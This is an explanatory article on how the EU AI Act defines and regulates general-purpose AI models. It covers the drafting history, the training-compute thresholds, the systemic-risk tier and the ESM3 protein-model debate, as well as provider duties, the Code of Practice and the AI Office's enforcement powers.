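# The general-purpose AI model as a legal category: the EU AI Act and laws elsewhere

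## What is a general-purpose AI model in EU law, and why was the category created?

A general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model, is a legal category in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers AI models that can do many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their products. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the standard case. A company that puts such a model on the EU market (its "provider") must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act associates with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these rules and has held enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers in US states and in other countries have worked with similar categories.

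The Commission's first draft of the Act had no category for general-purpose AI models. Negotiators added one between 2021 and 2023, after several versions, because the draft sorted AI by what people use it for, and some AI isn't made for one particular use.

### A law organised by purpose

The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 and based it largely on product safety law. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes its four levels of risk: the Act bans some applications, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones, requires only transparency from a third group and leaves the rest unregulated. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, for example, while a spam filter is not. A system's level depends on its "intended purpose", which the official text on the European Commission's *Article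 3* page defines as the use the provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

This suited older machine learning, in which every new task required a new model and a freshly labelled dataset. These models could be very narrow. Gstrein and colleagues mention one that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did significantly worse on similar scans from another. Around 2020, developers began training one very large model on an enormous amount of data, and they or their customers then adapted it to many different tasks.

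Gstrein and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no obvious place on a scale that ranks uses by risk, because it has no specific purpose to which a risk level could attach. It is also hard to decide who should be responsible for it. The developer controls the training but does not know that a customer will use the model to rank job applicants, while the customer may have no way to find out what went into the model. A law that puts nearly all its duties on one "provider" has to choose between them or divide the duties.

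### The definition, piece by piece

Article 3(63) of the final Act makes the model itself an object of regulation. It defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the provider places the model on the market, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their market release. Article 3 contains 68 definitions but does not define "AI model" on its own.

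The definition depends mainly on generality, which is also the hardest part to measure. The drafters gave one concrete hint about how to measure it in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a European Commission question-and-answer page, cites recital 98, under which a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and learned from a large amount of data through self-supervision at scale. In self-supervision, a model learns without human labels by predicting one part of the data from another, such as the next word of a sentence. Article 3(63) mentions self-supervision only as one case it covers, and *Recital 97* also lists unsupervised and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot take a model out of the category by changing the training method.

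Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example of models that can perform a "wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission accepts that a model confined to text or to images can also qualify if that medium is flexible enough, and so can a model that its developer has tuned to be especially good in a single field. It is unclear how well a model must perform these tasks to do so "competently". In its general FAQ on the Act, the Commission concedes that the definition has no specific criteria that a provider could apply to its own model. The Commission's Guidelines of July 2025 offer a rule of thumb based mainly on the amount of computation used in training.

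Integration depends on what others could do with the model, whether or not anyone has done it. Recital 97 lists software libraries, application programming interfaces (connections through which one program calls another), downloads and physical copies as ways of placing a model on the market. Under the same recital, a company that runs its model inside its own publicly available app has also placed the model on the market, even if it never sells the model.

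The exclusion for research ends when a model reaches the market, and some duties apply even earlier. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which it may learn before training finishes. In practice, the exclusion protects research that never leads to a commercial product much better than it protects product development. Recital 97 also exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission interprets this exemption as not covering providers of systemic-risk models.

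### A model and a system built on it

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT show the difference between a model and a system. GPT-3.5 was a trained model, a very large set of parameters that, given some text, produces a likely continuation. ChatGPT was the product OpenAI built around it, with a window to type in and the software that runs the conversation. Under recital 97, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. ChatGPT is also a "general-purpose AI system", which Article 3(66) defines as a system that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes.

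Suppose that a recruitment firm connects the same model to a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is a single-purpose, high-risk AI system. The firm is a "downstream provider" and is responsible for the tool under the high-risk rules, which apply from December 2027. The model's developer must meet the obligations for GPAI models whether or not the tool exists. According to the European Commission, the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for GPAI models apply whatever the eventual use.

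The AI Act has no separate chapter for general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes them as a subset of AI systems, which the Act regulates according to risk like any other. The Act also has no specific rules for models that are not general-purpose, according to *Zooming in on AI* on the legal news site JD Supra. The chapter on GPAI models is therefore an exception in a law about AI systems. It has proved flexible so far. When asked about AI agents, programs that take actions as well as produce text, the European Commission said the existing definitions are sufficient because an agent will typically contain a GPAI model and count as an AI system.

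### From "systems" to "foundation models" to "models"

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of both the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the directly elected European Parliament. The Council took up the problem first. Its presidency, which chairs the talks and drafts compromises, rotates among member states every six months, and Slovenia held it in late 2021.

The Slovenian presidency proposed that the provider of a general purpose AI system should be whoever gave it an intended purpose and marketed it for that purpose, rather than its original developer. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report from November of that year, explains that general purpose technology may become part of another company's system, where its original provider has little or no influence over compliance.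 Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the accompanying recital, under which such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Since nearly everything in the Act depended on a system's intended purpose, general purpose systems would have fallen outside its scope until someone gave them a regulated use.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. Its text of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems that the provider intends to perform generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, translation or question answering. If such a system might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, its provider had to meet many of the high-risk requirements, including risk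 management, data governance and technical documentation. The provider also had to help the companies that built on the system. The stated aim was to share responsibilities fairly along the supply chain. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

The drafting shows how poorly the idea of general-purpose AI fit into a law based on intended purposes. Under the French text, the "intended purpose" of these systems was to mean any possible high-risk use. Taken literally, this would have required a provider to manage the risks of every high-risk use anyone might think of. But a provider could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

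The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept general purpose systems in the law but left the Commission to adapt their obligations later through implementing acts, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and it no longer seemed reasonable to leave those obligations for later.

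On 14 June 2023, Parliament voted to regulate the "foundation model" instead, a term from AI research for a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The duties would apply to the model before anyone built it into a system, and Parliament wrote them into the law itself rather than leaving them to the Commission. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative member Axel Voss, as explaining that Parliament wanted to look at the whole value chain, so that developers would test for faults such as language biases early on, whatever the final application.

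By late October 2023 negotiators from the three institutions had met four times, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), and had settled some of the easier points. Then the largest member states objected. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the approach to foundation models that Spain, by now in the chair, had proposed. In a joint paper that Reuters reported that November, the three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology as such, since the risks lay in the applications. For foundation models they wanted mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. (France had drafted the 2022 text that brought general purpose systems in, but as chair of the Council,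 a role in which a country brokers between others.)

Their objection is serious, because the same model can write a birthday poem and screen benefit claims, and only the second use is likely to cause serious harm. The objection was also consistent with the Act's original design. Its weakness is that rules on applications alone would hold the company at the end of the supply chain responsible for faults introduced during training, which that company may be unable to see or repair.

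In its compromise of 28 November 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Spanish presidency observed that the Council and Parliament had the same concerns but had aimed at different parts of the chain. It joined the Council's "general purpose" to Parliament's "models" and described the result as technology-neutral, which overstated its neutrality. The new term avoided tying the law to one research label, but the law still regulated a technology, which was what the three governments disliked. They gained more from the substance of the compromise, in which the presidency promised "only very limited obligations" and made codes of practice a route to compliance.

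The compromise also set up two tiers of duties, with basic ones for all providers of GPAI models and additional ones for those whose models posed systemic risk. Under the draft, a model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a significant market impact if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a session of some 36 hours. The final Act keeps the word "models" and the two tiers, with several changes from the November draft:

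- The computing threshold fell tenfold, to 10^25 operations, which brings more models into the stricter tier.
- The number of users became one of the criteria for the Commission to weigh when it designates a model.
- The duty to evaluate models, which the draft placed on every provider, now falls only on providers in the stricter tier.
- "Significant generality" entered the definition.

The final text dropped the term "foundation model", as the law firm CMS notes. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it on 21 May. Gstrein and colleagues suspect that its loose and flexible wording may have made agreement possible.

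### Counting training compute

The thresholds are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in floating point, the format computers use for most non-whole numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into a model. Providers may choose how to estimate it, and the European Commission's Guidelines describe two methods. The first is based on the model's architecture. For a typical language model, engineers multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words) and then by six, so 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens give about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The second is based on the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that capacity, reach the same total in about 17 days.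 The count is cumulative and includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless those data are publicly accessible, but it excludes the compute used to train the model that generated them.

### Which texts bind, and which only explain

The official documents on GPAI models differ in legal force, and only the AI Act itself, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding. Its recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties on their own, even though they contain much of the detail about generality and internal use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left Articles 3(63) and 3(66) unchanged.

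The European Commission's Guidelines of July 2025 set out how it understands the Act's main concepts. They are not legally binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the Act differently should expect to defend its reading, possibly in court. The Code of Practice, published the same month, is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it as a way for providers to demonstrate that they meet their obligations, and a provider that does not sign it must show that it complies by other adequate means.

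The Questions and Answers page has the least formal standing of these texts, though it is often the easiest to read. The AI Office published questions and answers alongside the first draft of the Code in November 2024 (IEU Monitoring, 2024). The page explains what GPAI models and systemic-risk models are, who counts as a provider, and what obligations providers have. It also covers open-source release, the development phase, fine-tuning, the role of the Code, and the AI Office's powers.

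In December 2024, the European Commission's web page *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) listed user numbers, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for designating a systemic-risk model. By the end of March 2025, the Commission had added evaluations of the model's capabilities. In the March version, it still promised "further clarifications" on several points, including what counts as a GPAI model and when a company that fine-tunes one becomes a provider. It answered these questions in the Guidelines that July.

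The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, now has a broader list of frequently asked questions that answers many of the same questions. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) reported that the AI Office had compiled its GPAI answers from webinar queries and stakeholder submissions. The answers on that list also change. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) gave 2 August 2027 as the date by which the whole Act would apply, but after the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave 2 August 2028.

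Older answers can therefore mislead readers. In March 2025, the Questions and Answers page stated that the Commission might approve the Code through an implementing act, giving it general validity across the Union. The legislators removed that power in July 2026, reasoning that codes of practice have limited legal effect. Providers can now rely on a code once the authorities have assessed it as adequate.

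## When does a model count, and when is it presumed to pose systemic risk?

A developer must determine whether its model falls in the GPAI category and, if so, whether it belongs in the basic tier or the systemic-risk tier. Training compute is the main test for both. The Commission's non-binding Guidelines set the threshold for the category at 10^23 FLOP, and the Act sets the threshold for the systemic-risk tier at 10^25 FLOP. The rules allow exceptions at both thresholds.

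### The line at 10^23 FLOP

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model should count as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. The Commission chose this "indicative criterion" because it thought a precise list of capabilities and tasks was not feasible, and because it wanted a test that small developers could check easily.

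A single compute threshold can replace recital 98's two criteria, a billion parameters and a "large amount of data", because training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission compared the threshold with eight unnamed models of roughly that size, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold corresponds only loosely to model size, so one of the eight falls below it with 3.8 billion parameters, while another exceeds it with only 600 million because its developer trained it on far more data.

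The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it to 10^23 in the final version because the examples below that level were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it decided were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

The second half of the criterion concerns what a model can generate. It covers language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other medium gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The Commission admits that image and video models usually do less, but includes them because they can produce such varied content.

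The compute threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, writing songs or sharpening images, is not a GPAI model even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually general. The Guidelines give nine examples of models that fall outside the category but none of a small model that falls inside it, so developers of models below the threshold have little guidance on whether their models qualify.

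### The line at 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51, a GPAI model falls into the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs. The Act leaves the Commission to specify the "indicators and benchmarks" for identifying high-impact capabilities. In the meantime, it presumes that any GPAI model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption shifts the burden of proof from the Commission to the provider, which has to show that its model is not among the most advanced.

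Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Six times the parameters times the tokens gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold of 10^25. With 120 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, just above it. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, which is larger than either model's distance from the threshold. In a close case, what the developer includes in the count can therefore affect whether the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

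The Guidelines count compute in two ways. Below the systemic-risk tier, only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts. To test a model against the 10^25 threshold, the provider has to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to its capabilities. This includes the training compute of any models merged into it and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded. Running a model without training it takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so if the 100-billion-parameter model above also generated 6 trillion tokens of private training text, that would add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and push it over the threshold.

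Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. They may also leave out the training of a "teacher" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This last exclusion seems to me the most awkward, because the smaller model can pick up much of the teacher's ability while its own count stays low.

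A provider can't reset the count by releasing a new version. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider later builds on that run as part of the same model.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start before training begins. Providers plan their compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant digits and explain how the provider calculated it.

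With its notification, a provider may argue that its model is an exception, either because the model lacks high-impact capabilities or because it poses no systemic risk despite having them. To argue that the model lacks these capabilities, the provider can use benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them.

The second argument is possible because of how Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose systemic risk in the Act's sense. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to things like public health and security, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. On this reading, high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient. Article 51 seems to conflict with this, since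 it puts a model in the stricter tier based on its capabilities alone. The European Commission reconciles the two articles by treating the classification as a starting point, because models with such capabilities typically present systemic risks but may not in some cases.

It is hard to think of a model that would succeed on this ground. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave the tier, because in its view the risk remains and the provider still has to manage it. Limiting access to a few vetted laboratories looks very much like a safeguard, so a company probably could not rely on that either.

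The first argument is more promising, and it should get easier to make over time for a given amount of compute. The European Commission says that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, and that it will consider how far a model exceeds 10^25. A provider whose model is just over that threshold has a better case once the leading models are far above it.

A provider that contests the classification must still comply with the extra duties while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

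### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune models that others developed, and the Act does not specify when this makes them providers. The European Commission's view is that they should become providers only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

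The test is relative because each token of further training takes more compute on a larger model. The number of parameters largely cancels out, so a modifier meets the test roughly when it trains on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. For the 120-billion-parameter model above, that means more than 5 trillion tokens, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for others. For very large models, this is much stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 10^26 FLOP on its modification without becoming a provider, while one that doesn't know becomes a provider at a thirtieth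 of that amount.

A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model enters the stricter tier and must notify the Commission. This seemed unlikely to happen when the Commission was drafting the rule. Out-Law News, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that the AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to make a company a provider. The Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

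### Designation, and the case of ESM3

The Commission can also decide to put a model in the stricter tier if the provider failed to notify it as required, or if a model below the threshold has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In the second case, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and the duties begin when it informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

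The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. By late July 2026, the panel of 60 independent experts had only "recently held its first meeting", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Alerts can therefore hardly have led to any designations before then.

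The official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. Neither the July announcement nor the Commission's summary page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, mentions a list or a designated model. However, the AI Office evidently has some idea of which models are in the tier. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office's requests of 24 August 2026 included extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

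ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale, shows how difficult designation could be. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so it can be used to design new proteins. Training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3 belongs in the stricter tier because it could help someone make a biological weapon. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that researchers disagree about how much biological tools add to the real danger.

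Article 51 allows a model below 10^25 FLOP to be designated as a systemic-risk model, but only if it is a GPAI model, and ESM3 may not be one. It generates proteins, whereas the Guidelines' criterion requires language, which Qureshi and colleagues take to mean human language. The Guidelines also exclude models built specifically for physical systems. The Act's text is less clear. ESM3 has more than the one billion parameters mentioned in recital 98, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that the legislators had biology in mind. But that reference could equally cover a language model that also handles proteins.

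Whether ESM3 counts as general-purpose depends on whether a model can be general within a single field. It predicts structures, annotates functions and designs sequences. A biologist might well call these distinct tasks, while someone outside biology would probably see one specialised tool. Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission could adopt the broader view now, designate ESM3 and preferably revise the Guidelines soon afterwards. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models, whether or not they are general-purpose, would be slower but more robust.

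They worry most about the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it. The legal case is weaker for that version than they suggest. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would fall below the 10^23 threshold and also fail the language requirement.

### Is 10^25 still the right test?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that compute is the wrong measure because a compute threshold can miss smaller AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large models that hardly anyone relies on. They start from finance, where systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system, usually through the connections between its parts. If many employers and lenders use the same biased model, its errors spread across all of them, however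 advanced it is. They therefore reject the idea that systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out online platforms by their reach, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the Union.

I think they are right about widespread bias, which doesn't require a frontier model. But reach is a poor test for some of the other dangers the tier is meant to address, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

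Compute also has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there are no users to count and no model to benchmark. The European Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable basis for now, partly because providers can calculate it fairly easily. Mistakes in a first filter are acceptable if they can be corrected. Providers have good reason to contest a classification they consider wrong, but missing a dangerous model below the threshold is harder to correct because the Commission has to find the model itself. That work may be slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex, lists the systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission had moved down its agenda.

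Governments have mostly objected to the number. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's MLex report *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The tier is meant for the "most advanced" models, so it makes less sense if it includes dozens of them.

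The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it "shall" do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware. Better hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold, which favours raising it. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same compute, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can now do more than one trained with that amount in 2023. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as they improve, but if it is to cover models that can do serious harm, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with one another, which favours the first aim, even though a model doesn't become safer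 when a competitor trains a larger one.

The review has been slow. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states that September, and it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. The internal note of February 2026 listed the review as a priority for the year, but in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. In May the Commission's summary page still described the threshold as "currently under review". Its FAQ, as of August 2026, says the Commission can adapt the threshold but gives no new figure. The Commission has also raised the possibility of adding further thresholds.

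## What must providers do, and how are the rules enforced?

Every provider of a GPAI model has a few documentation and copyright duties. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test their models and manage the dangers they find. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines, as Tech Policy Press noted.

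### The duties of every provider

Under Article 53, as the European Commission summarises it, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give downstream providers separate information on the model's intended tasks, its inputs and outputs, its training data and what they need to integrate it
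- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

A provider established outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union before it places the model on the market.

Providers must prepare one set of documents for the AI Office, which they hand over on request, and another for downstream companies, which they must send without being asked. The second set addresses a problem that troubled negotiators in 2021. A recruitment firm that builds a high-risk ranking tool on someone else's model cannot meet its own obligations unless it knows what the model does badly. The provider must keep both sets up to date for as long as the model is in use. A company that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model only has to document the changes and the new training data.

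The copyright policy builds on a 2019 EU directive, which lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. The provider must use state-of-the-art technology to find and respect these reservations. The public summary is meant to give rightsholders some idea of whether their work went into the model, but in August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had published only cursory information about their training data, or none.

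### Open-source models

Providers of free and open-source models need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform downstream providers or appoint an EU representative. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it, and they may not monetise the model. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a research-only licence would not qualify.

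The justification for requiring less documentation from open-source providers is that outsiders can examine an open model themselves, so it adds less. But nobody can read the training data off a model's parameters, so these providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

The open-source exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. Openness helps researchers study a model, but it also lets malicious users remove the safeguards. Some of the stricter duties suit open models poorly; for example, protecting parameters from theft has little point once they are public. Assessing risks before release, however, matters more than it does for a closed model, because the provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

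### The extra duties for systemic-risk models

Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission's list of dangers includes cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, loss of control over AI, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

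A provider does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in July 2026 that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*), but the provider does the evaluating.

### The Code of Practice

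Article 55 gives little detail on how to assess a risk or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice supplies much of this detail. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, over three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants. The Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

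A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter first writes a framework for assessing and managing systemic risks across its models. For each model, it must then consider four risks (loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and look for others. It analyses each risk by testing the model, modelling how harm could occur, and estimating the likelihood and severity of that harm.

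The company then compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance, leaving a margin for error. If the risks are acceptable, it may go ahead. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess it again. By the time of release, it must send the AI Office a report on the model that explains the decision. Because companies set their own tiers, the effectiveness of this process depends heavily on whether the AI Office is willing to tell a company that its tiers are too lenient.

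The chapter's eighth commitment also requires signatories to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The people who hold these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from October, concentrates on how to divide the four responsibilities, which it describes as the part most in need of clarification.

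The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it had to show in some other way that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission replies that the Code creates no new obligations and doesn't extend existing ones.

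Both sides are partly right. The Code is much more specific than Article 55, which doesn't mention risk tiers or safety margins. But a company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Providers that sign the Code mainly gain predictability. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which should also mean less paperwork. It also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a provider has made under a code.

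Signing the Code does not prove compliance, however. As adopted in 2024, Article 53 lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but it grants a "presumption of conformity" only to those that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU's standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. This difference supports the argument that a provider can use the Code as a recognised way to show compliance, but that doing so does not shift the burden of proof to the Commission. On that view, the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act despite following the Code. Such a case would be awkward to bring, since the Commission itself has to assess whether the Code is adequate.

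### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The July 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give the GPAI Code general validity. The Commission had never used that power, so the position of signatories changed little.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The European Union's Omnibus extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and of models, in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary and under the same safeguards. A GPAI provider could use such data to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, which is hard to do without knowing who belongs to which group.

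The new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. It doesn't apply to a model on its own, but many GPAI providers also sell systems such as image generators or chatbots. The ban covers such a provider if its system is intended to produce this material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to produce it and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capability.

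### Powers, fines and staff

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, require corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

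Eight days later, detailed rules for evaluations and fines came into force. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can require access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, at any level the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, since a company that could watch the tests could prepare for them.

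In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. Otherwise, a provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The Commission has five years to impose the fine. If the conduct was continuous, the five years start when it ends.

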